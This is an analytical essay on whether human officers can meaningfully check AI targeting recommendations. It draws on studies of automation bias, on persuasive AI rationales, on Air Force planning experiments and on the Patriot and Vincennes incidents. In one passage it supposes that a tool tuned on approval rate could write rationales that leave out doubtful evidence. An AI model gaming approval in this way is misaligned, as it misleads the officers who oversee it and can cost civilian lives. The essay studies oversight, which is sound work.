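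Advice also changes people's choices when the question has no right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. The adviser then argued for protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again, though only about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

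The study had no group that answered the question several times without advice, so some participants may have changed their answers just because they reconsidered. The result is still relevant to proportionality, where a commander can't look up the answer either. If half of all officers would change their proportionality judgment after reading one paragraph of advice, which paragraph they read first matters a great deal.

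### What officers say about trust

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports a survey of American officers about fighting alongside AI, with nearly 100 responses from a convenience sample. Lushenko varied nine attributes of the technology, including how forces would use it and with what oversight (*Trust but verify*, Modern War Institute printing). Officers were generally doubtful about working with such machines, and their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective it seemed and how well regulated it was. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines trust in AI for strategic decisions, using an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges.

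Doubt of this kind offers limited protection, because a sceptical officer with forty nominations to review may still approve them all. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust. None of these surveys included a wrong recommendation for officers to find, so they don't measure how many an officer would catch.

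### Explanations often raise agreement with right and wrong advice alike

The obvious remedy is to have the system explain itself, and people like explanations, but any added trust is an improvement only if it goes to the right recommendations. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces part of the abstract of a study which found that trust in military AI varies with the information on the interface. A reader who commented on the post took the results to mean that people trusted the AI more in targeting decisions when they could see its inputs.

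Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the answer. Working with the AI improved people's results, but explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

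Explanations from language models seem to have the same effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. However, they relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

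That second result is encouraging for the tests of coherence set out earlier, because it means ordinary readers notice some contradictions. But a developer who trains a model to write more smoothly without making it more accurate will remove some of the contradictions that warn people of a mistake.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of checking a factual claim. One group read a model's explanation of whether the claim was true, and the other read passages retrieved from an encyclopedia. The people who read explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they tended to accept the model's answer when it was wrong. An army that measured only speed and average accuracy would probably choose the explanations.

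Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved a decision, as target checking does. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

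People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overrode good advice too often. This supports Arkin's side of the argument about whether a person should check an accurate machine. But the experiments mostly counted all mistakes equally, and striking a school is far worse than failing to strike a warehouse.

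### When an explanation makes checking easy

In some experiments, explanations did help people catch mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people had to work out which exit a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit, and for some people it also marked a route. The marked route made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. In hard mazes, people who saw a marked route followed fewer wrong suggestions, because tracing a route is much quicker than finding one.

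The researchers explain this as a trade-off in which people accept advice without checking when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. An explanation that takes as long to examine as the problem itself doesn't reduce that effort, and neither does one that gives the reader nothing to compare with the facts. People also checked more carefully when a right answer earned them more money.

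Fok and Weld reviewed the experiments and concluded that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2024). They argue that most explanations don't let the person do this, because in many tasks no explanation could. For example, showing which words led an AI to label a review positive doesn't prove that the review is positive.

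Some explanations for target recommendations are easier to check than others. An officer can check "Shells visible on the loading bay at 06:40, camera 3" by opening the video, much as people could check the marked route through the maze. To check "Pattern of activity consistent with ammunition storage", she would have to redo the whole analysis. The heat map that led a submarine officer to a whaling harpoon helped, like the maze route, because it pointed to something he could recognise for himself.

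But unlike a marked route, a citation doesn't contain everything needed to check it. In the earlier case of four reports picked out of forty, making each one easier to open would only have made the officer more confident.

Making people think before they see the advice can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to swap an ingredient in a meal for a healthier one, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they still followed a good deal of it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

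Making a judgment before hearing the recommendation can't be enough by itself, because the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments did so and most of them still deferred to the robot. They had no evidence to go back to, whereas participants in the meal task could still see the ingredients on the screen.

Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The review rated designs that push people to verify an output independently as the most effective.

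### A rationale written to convince

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Approving a strike differs from giving to charity, and an officer reading a one-page report isn't in conversation with a canvasser. She also has training, and perhaps access to the evidence. But the AI made a better case than debating champions, who argue either side for a living, so we can't take comfort in the idea that an expert reader will sense when a machine is merely making a good case.

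*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, suggests how this could go wrong. They tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and found that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A rationale for a strike is supposed to be full of facts, so the amount of detail is a poor sign of its quality.

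A targeting tool can come to give misleading rationales without anyone intending it. Suppose a contractor measures the tool by the share of its nominations that officers approve, and adjusts it every month to raise that share. Better nominations would raise it, but so would rationales that leave out a satellite image that casts doubt on the target. The contractor couldn't tell from the approval rate alone which had happened.

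The officer can't rely on how convinced she feels either. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot endorsed their answer, although the endorsement was random. If a system can write a convincing paragraph for almost any building, a convincing paragraph is very little evidence about the building. She should ask whether the paragraph would have read much the same if the building were a furniture depot. If so, it gives her no reason to approve the strike.

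If a system is usually right, a persuasive rationale mostly helps, because it leads over-cautious officers to approve sound recommendations they would otherwise have refused. It does harm in the minority of cases where the system is wrong, and an average across all cases can hide that harm.

### What a catch rate means over 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who catches 70 percent of the wrong ones rejects 35 and lets 15 through. She might also reject 10 percent of the 950 sound ones, or 95.

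The officer has cut the number of wrong strikes from 50 to 15 by rejecting 130 recommendations. Nearly three in four of those recommendations were sound, so to an outsider she seems mostly to get in the way. The number of rejections doesn't show how well she picks out the wrong recommendations, because an officer who rejected 130 at random would catch only six or seven wrong ones.

Now suppose the system starts to write very persuasive rationales. The officer rejects only 4 percent of the sound recommendations, or 38, but her catch rate drops to 50 percent, so 25 wrong ones get through. She makes 937 correct decisions instead of 890, which improves her accuracy by the usual measure, but there are ten more wrong strikes.

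| Case | Recommendations | Wrong | Catch rate | Wrong ones approved | Sound ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 50 | 70% | 15 | 95 |
| Persuasive rationales | 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 38 |
| Rarer errors, same vigilance | 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 3 | 99 |
| Rarer errors, lower vigilance | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 7 | 20 |
| The same, with five times as many recommendations | 5,000 | 50 | 30% | 35 | 99 |

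In the third row, only seven of the officer's 106 rejections are justified, even though she checks as well as before, because only 1 percent of the recommendations are wrong. She and her commander will probably notice that her objections are nearly always mistaken, and most officers would then find it hard to keep checking in the same way.

Experiments suggest that most people don't catch wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss significantly more errors when an aid is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. In a 1993 study, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine system while doing two other tasks. The participants noticed 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability varied and 33 percent when it was constant.

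People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without automation. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

The advice in the West Point and drone experiments was wrong about half the time, far more often than any armed force would knowingly accept in a system it fielded. If a system were wrong only once in a hundred recommendations, the cadets would probably catch a smaller share of its errors, because they would have far less reason to expect one. Nobody appears to have tested cadets under those conditions.

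In the fourth row, her assumed catch rate falls to 30 percent, close to the rate for Parasuraman's participants when the automation's reliability was constant. Seven wrong recommendations get through, fewer than the 15 in the starting case. Even with no check at all, the better system would let only 10 through. For a fixed number of recommendations, reducing the system's error rate can therefore save more civilians than making the officer more careful.

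In the last row, the number of recommendations is no longer fixed, because an army that trusts its system more will probably use it more. With five times as many recommendations and the same low vigilance, people miss 35 wrong ones, more than twice as many as with the worse system.

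## Is human verification meaningful at machine speed?

Software can propose targets faster than any staff can examine them, but whether human verification is meaningful depends mostly on how soon the force must act. A warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow, so an army that strikes it today without checking has chosen to skip the check. If a missile launcher is about to drive away, staff have time for a question or two. When a missile is seconds from a ship, nobody can verify much, and the human decisions that matter are the earlier ones about what the defences may fire at.

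### Three tempos

Staff prepare planned strikes over days or longer. Most of the targets, such as bridges and depots, do not move, and an officer with doubts can ask for another satellite image.

Fleeting targets appear and vanish within minutes, as when a launcher comes out of a tunnel, fires and drives off. The staff may have live video of the launcher, but they have no time to ask another agency a question and wait for the answer.

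Missile and cyber defence can leave people only seconds to act. A fast-moving object on radar, or malicious code spreading through a network, may cause harm before anyone could read a paragraph about it.

A single strike can require some checks that must be done in minutes and others that can be done well in advance. A building that has stood for decades can become a target for one afternoon because intelligence indicates that a commander is visiting. Staff then have minutes to find out whether he is there, but they could have found out what the building is months earlier. Similarly, nobody knows where a launcher will appear, but staff can map the clinics and schools along its likely roads before the war starts.

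### What a meaningful check requires

A person who checks a recommendation needs five things:

- enough time to open the evidence, and to act if it looks wrong;
- information that could count against the recommendation, such as the date of the source;
- competence, both in the subject and in the ways the system tends to fail;
- authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper;
- an independent basis for judgement, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on the system or its data.

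She needs all five, because more of one can't make up for the lack of another. The officer with the flour warehouse had full authority, but it didn't help her without a newer image. Authority is also easy to overestimate. If an officer must explain every refusal to a commander who wants forty strikes by evening, she will probably refuse only in the worst cases.

| Test | Planned strike | Fleeting target | Defence in seconds |
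|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually enough, with enough staff | A question or two | Almost none |
| Information | A full file | Live video, a map, little background | Speed, height, course and radio replies |
| Competence | Specialists can review the case | Whoever is on shift | Only what training has already provided |
| Authority | Depends on the commander | Hesitating may amount to refusing | Often just a veto |
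| Independent basis | Another agency or a new image | A second sensor, if one is nearby | Another radar or ship, if the crew can reach it |

Congress heard evidence on the problem in September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The list included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to show how long American officers spend on each target.

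### What a refusal rate can show

An army could answer such critics by publishing how often its officers refuse a recommendation, but the rate alone doesn't show whether they refuse the right ones.

A refusal rate of zero is more informative. Suppose a system is wrong once in a hundred recommendations and officers catch 30 percent of its mistakes. They should refuse about three in 1,000 recommendations, and the chance of no refusals in that many is about 5 percent. Over 5,000 recommendations, it is almost zero. A long run without refusals therefore means that the system is almost never wrong or that the officers catch almost nothing. Determining which is true requires separate evidence about the system's mistakes.

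A change in the refusal rate can also be a warning. If refusals fall from 4 percent to 1 percent in the week the target list triples, and nobody has improved the software, officers are probably rushing their checks. But armies may count refusals differently. When an officer rightly sends a target back for a newer image, her headquarters may record a delay instead of a refusal.

### Checking 5,000 targets a day

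According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, said that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

Processing a target is different from striking it. "Processing" could mean detecting an object, adding it to a list or matching it with a weapon, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 5,000 were real targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, nevertheless wrote of American forces "hitting" that many. The daily number of strikes in Iran was far lower. Manson put the total at about 12,000 targets in roughly the first 40 days, or 300 a day on average, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

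The figures below show how much work there would be if a person had to check everything Maven processed. They assume that targets arrive at a steady rate. A post is one seat that the army staffs day and night.

| Time per check | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 hours, 1 post | 28 hours, 2 posts |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours, 7 posts | 833 hours, 35 posts |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours, 42 posts | 5,000 hours, 209 posts |

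Staffing 35 posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 105 people a day, plus cover for leave and illness. An army that once used more than 2,000 people for a single targeting cell could find that many officers. American forces actually struck an average of 300 targets a day, and 13 posts would have been enough to review each one for an hour. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person, who could review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift at ten minutes each.

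Bursts are harder to staff for. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a think-tank report on the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Giving each decision ten minutes would take 167 people working at once. With 35 people, the last decision would wait nearly five hours, which is fine for a bridge and useless for a launcher. (Campaigners sometimes describe this goal as 1,000 strikes an hour, but a tactical decision need not be a strike.)

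The defence commentary site War on the Rocks uses a different calculation, dividing 24 hours by the thousand strikes of the war's first day to get about 86 seconds per decision. That would be the average time available if one person had made every decision in turn that day, but several people can work in parallel, and planners chose many of the targets beforehand.

Even a generous allowance of minutes for each decision ensures only that reviewers have enough time. Manson said judging the speed of these decisions would require the military to disclose how long it spends on each one and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

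### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams write tools, which are tried in simulated combat by battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

In the first sprint, in April 2025, the battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. An official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the machines made about as many errors as people. Because the managers always used the software second, practice may explain some of the gain.

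In the July 2025 sprint, which involved choosing the best weapon for each target, the software's accuracy was again "on par" with people's, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Major General Robert Claude was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for which sensor suits the weather. People's plans may have had just as many faults, but a hurried officer is much more likely to miss a subtle fault than an absurd one.

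Two companies in that sprint each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No staff could verify the roughly 300 solutions to each problem, but a commander carries out only one plan, so his staff can concentrate on the one he prefers. Staff can't narrow their checking this way for target nominations, because an army may strike every building on the list.

The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the most striking result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to come up with courses of action, and that only 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans met the same standard.

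Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the experiments, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reworked the briefing data so that its software could process it, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. The experiment also compares the best of several tools with people in general.

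Later experiments have produced fewer numbers. In May 2026 an air battle manager told the Air Force that his team could now do five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had once needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The latest sprint, in July 2026, moved towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Plans for such problems will be harder to score as right or wrong.

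These experiments are good evidence that software can save planners time, but weak evidence about verification, because the official accounts don't report how many flawed plans the battle managers caught. The organisers also supplied the facts, so presumably no plan could fail because a target had been misidentified. But staff could spend the time saved on checking. If people need 19 minutes to write a plan and software needs one, staff could examine the software's plan for 18 minutes without taking longer than before.

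### Vincennes and Patriot

Air defence shows what can go wrong when people have only minutes or seconds to decide. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that its computerised combat system, Aegis, had tracked an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Members of the crew nevertheless reported a military code and a descent towards the ship. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role in the misidentification, which some accounts instead blame on Aegis.

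Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His own ship's computer held data that could have corrected him, and information from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, agreed with it. But he relied on what his crew told him, so having a person in the loop did not prevent the ship from shooting down the airliner. Crowe recommended changes to the displays, partly so that captains and their main assistants would not have to keep shifting their attention between screens.

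During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. Patriot missiles also killed an American Navy pilot ten days after the Tornado was shot down.

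The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The software's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, though Iraq posed a much narrower threat. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

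The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. If software misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

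The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also judged that at least eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded, so the speed of engagement probably saved lives, though it also contributed to the deaths of three airmen.

### Is the check already a fiction?

Some people conclude that the human in the loop mostly serves to reassure everyone else. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that there is little point in using the system if a person independently redoes its work, and little point in having the person there if she doesn't.

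Manson's reporting gives this view some support. In 2023 and 2024 she found that people took part at six points in the military's decision cycle, and that Maven replaced them at three of those points and made them supervisors at another. The commander still made the final decision. She also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but came around, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.

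That account is troubling, but it comes from one man, and his clicks may only have moved targets on to the next stage. It is also unclear how many of them were wrong. By the five tests, he seems to have lacked information and probably an independent basis for judgement. More time would have helped only if he had used it to check other sources.

The dilemma is less convincing for planned strikes, because checking a target takes much less work than finding it. Software may search a million images to find one depot, and the officer then has to look only at that depot. The opinion piece itself accepts that some reviewers catch errors the machine has missed. For a fleeting target, a second camera may be able to catch such errors in half a minute.

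In missile defence, human verification is close to a formality. The Patriot crew did little more than confirm a classification they had no good way to test. Yet the Defense Science Board looked at the same failures and asked for more human involvement, so finding that a check is ineffective doesn't settle whether to remove it or fix it.

### Can staff put their time where it matters?

Human verification may still be meaningful if people give some recommendations more attention than others. A trench in an empty desert takes less checking than a warehouse beside a housing estate. A headquarters with 35 posts staffed around the clock has about 50,000 minutes of checking time a day. If it spends two minutes on each of 4,000 simple targets, it has about 42 minutes for each of the remaining 1,000.

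This is probably the best use of a limited staff, but someone has to sort the targets, and a wrong label can put a target in the wrong group. The school in Minab, for example, would have looked like an easy case to anyone who believed its database entry. War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which software quietly determines which options a commander sees. Sorting by features that don't depend on the label, such as the age of the evidence or the distance to the nearest homes, would reduce the danger.

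For fleeting targets, most verification has to happen beforehand. If staff have already mapped the clinics near a road, the officer on shift can use her two minutes to check whether the vehicle is a launcher. In missile defence, a crew has no time for such checks once the alarm sounds, but if they know when friendly aircraft are due, they have at least one good reason to hesitate.

### Should people set the limits in advance?

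Others argue that a rival who takes people out of the loop will be faster. Military writers often describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the quicker side has the advantage. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that also calls for serious attention to the risks, accepts that AI can speed up this loop enough to affect the outcome of a fight. If so, people would do better to decide beforehand where, when and against what targets a system may act, and then let it proceed.

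The case for acting without human approval is strongest in cyber defence. The Cipher Brief piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. A defender who waits for someone to approve each repair may lose the network first. Unlike a missile strike, a mistakenly blocked connection can also usually be reversed.

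A similar argument applies to missile defence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* gives his example of an interceptor in space that might hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Nobody could usefully review the decision in that time. People can set limits in advance instead, but those limits are only as good as their guess about the war they will fight, and the Patriot's criteria suited a different war. Somebody has to keep revising the limits once the fighting starts.

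Advance limits work less well for fleeting targets, because the system may fail to tell a launcher from a lorry. A rule that allowed attacks only in an empty stretch of desert would at least keep most mistakes away from civilians. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose (2026) that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Even under a carefully written rule, a system that picks its own targets has moved some way towards control.

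For planned strikes, a rival's speed is a poor reason to skip verification, because a warehouse stays in place however good the enemy's software is. Hitting many real targets at once can stop an enemy from dispersing its forces, so speed does have value, but mistakenly hitting a flour warehouse doesn't help do that.

### Who chose the pace?

The remaining view is that commanders choose the tempo and should have to justify that choice like any other. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote him at the start of *Beyond Targeting*. Even when AI makes that speed possible, someone still has to decide whether to use the saved time for more targets or for better checks.

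This seems right for planned strikes. On the figures above, spending an hour on each target struck in Iran would have required 13 posts on an average day. The opening day would have required 42, or fewer if staff had started earlier in the week.

People can also die because of delays, since an enemy launcher that planners leave for later may fire before it is struck. That is a good reason to check launchers first, but a much weaker reason to strike an unchecked warehouse, which threatens nobody that day.

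More strikes don't necessarily bring a war's aims closer either. Manson observed in April that the United States had hit its 12,000 targets without achieving its goals. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical lawful strike on an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. The target is correct and the expected civilian harm is acceptable, but killing him would almost certainly end the talks. A staff working through hundreds of approvals an hour has little chance to raise such an objection. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that lawyers assess proportionality strike by strike, so a thousand individually lawful strikes can kill thousands of civilians in a day.

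Commanders have less choice with fleeting targets, because the enemy decides when the launcher comes out. They can still decide how many observers to keep on shift and whether to let a doubtful vehicle go. Once a missile is in the air, the enemy sets the pace entirely, but the crew's own side has already made many of the important choices. In 2003 these included how broad the Patriot software's criteria for identifying a missile were, how far crews should trust the software, and how much practice they got with false alarms.

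## Which arrangements make a human check more reliable?

Commanders can choose from about ten measures to improve checks. The most useful ones probably make staff look at new evidence, because the errors at Minab and Belgrade were in records that later reviewers also relied on. The most direct way to test a check is to plant known errors among the recommendations. Hardly any of these measures seem to have been tested in a published trial in a targeting headquarters, so most of the evidence comes from airports, software development and online experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that studies of how people oversee AI have mostly used artificial tasks, and people may behave differently in a war.

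The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Error it should catch | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by consequence | Grave mistakes that a quick review would miss | Little, since it moves time from simple cases to grave ones |
| Limits on place, time and type of target | Strikes outside the situation that planners had in mind | Days of planning, then seconds per target |
| Forced stop on old intelligence | Records that are out of date | Minutes if a recent image exists, hours if not |
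| Judging before seeing the system's answer | Deference to the system | A full review of each case |
| Second reviewer or AI critic | Mistakes that the first reviewer missed | Twice the staff time, or minutes to check a critic's objection |
| Planted errors | Checks that catch too little | A few percent more reviews, plus preparation |
| Caps on reviewers' workload | Mistakes from haste and fatigue | More staff or fewer targets |
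| Logs | Mistakes that would otherwise happen again | Almost none before a strike, days of investigation after one |
| Training | Mistakes of a known kind | Days or weeks away from duty |
| Repeated assessment during use | Faults that appear only in the field | A permanent staff |

### Sorting, limits and forced stops

Sorting gives the most serious cases to the most careful reviewers. To avoid relying on a target's label, the person sorting could ask how many people would die if the label were wrong. For the school in Minab, that would have meant finding out who might be in the building.

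Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders base their rules for using a system on context and risk, though they don't test this. The time that sorting saves also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. Perhaps the second system gave better signals of which answers were doubtful. An army choosing between two targeting tools should therefore measure how much review each one needs, as well as how often it is right.

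Advance limits restrict what the software may recommend. A commander might allow only vehicles as targets, only north of the river, and only for the next 48 hours. Anything else would need approval from a higher headquarters. The geographic limit could keep a mislabelled school in a town outside the permitted area off the list, but it wouldn't exclude a mislabelled flour warehouse inside that area.

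People can also widen limits under pressure. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel used its targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and then changed its policy. An army can make limits harder to widen by having each change expire after a day or two, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the number of strikes. Neither rule would stop a government that wanted to remove the limits.

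A forced stop requires a review date for every important fact in a target file. After that date, the software won't send the target on for approval until someone adds newer evidence about that fact. The date should depend on how quickly the fact can change, since a warehouse can change hands in a week, while a bridge usually remains in use for decades. This rule would have stopped the file on the flour warehouse, whose label was six years old, and very probably the file on the school in Minab.

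Palantir's new re-review function may do part of this job, but staff can presumably dismiss its flags. A clearer display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the screen had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

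A forced stop fails if someone renews the date without looking at the building. The software should therefore require the evidence itself, such as a dated image, and record who added it. Staff can do much of this work before a war. At ten minutes per target, 21 people could check 1,000 fixed targets in one eight-hour shift.

### Helping the reviewer to judge for herself

The experiments described earlier suggest that people defer less if they judge a case before they see the advice, provided they can still look at the evidence. The software could show a reviewer the images and reports but hide the system's label until she has written down what she thinks the building is and how sure she is. She would still miss an error in the reports themselves.

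A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the system's label takes longer, because she loses the head start of a recommendation. A headquarters that reviews 300 recommendations a day could do this for 30 of them. At an hour each, that would take 30 hours, or about four people's shifts. The written answers would also show how often reviewers drop their own view once they see the label.

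Caps limit how many recommendations a person reviews in a shift, or how long they work without a break. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Their performance fell by only 2 percent at first, then declined more steeply.

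Reading a target file differs from looking at a bag, so an army would have to find its own limit. Suppose it allows 24 recommendations per reviewer per shift, at 20 minutes each. Reviewing 300 a day would then take 13 people. If only eight are on duty, a queue forms, and the commander has to find more staff or drop some targets. Without a cap, the eight would probably give each target less time, and the commander might never notice.

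Training should include practice in finding mistakes, since a short course on AI might only make officers trust it more. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on tasks where they found them. An officer could learn to ask what she would expect to see if the warehouse held flour, and whether she has looked for it.

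Some evidence from airports suggests that this kind of practice works. Schwaninger and Wales reported that screeners performed better after a year of computer-based training. Probasco and colleagues want operators to qualify through both classroom work and experience, and those whose systems support lethal decisions to take an examination. They also want commanders to recertify whole units frequently, because a system's surroundings keep changing.

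### Two checks can share one mistake

If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one in 9 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3). But if they read the same wrong record, the second may miss everything the first missed, leaving their combined miss rate at 30 percent.

Most pairs of reviewers will be only partly independent. Suppose there are 100 wrong recommendations, and 20 of them come from a shared record whose errors neither reviewer can detect. Each reviewer also misses 10 of the other 80, independently. On average, both will miss about one of those 80 (80 × (10/80)² = 1.25). Together they miss about 21 of the 100, compared with 30 for one reviewer. Letting the second reviewer consult another source about the 20 would help more than adding a third reviewer who reads the same file.

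A second AI model is also a less useful check when it is likely to make the same errors as the first. If both models read the same database, the second will take in the database's errors too. If both learned from the same images, they may misread a new image in the same way. Two copies of a single model share both weaknesses. Buying the second model from another company helps only partly, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

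An army can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by testing both on the same 100 known errors. If each misses 30 and nine of those are the same, their mistakes look independent. If 25 are the same, the second checker adds little, because it catches only five of the errors the first missed.

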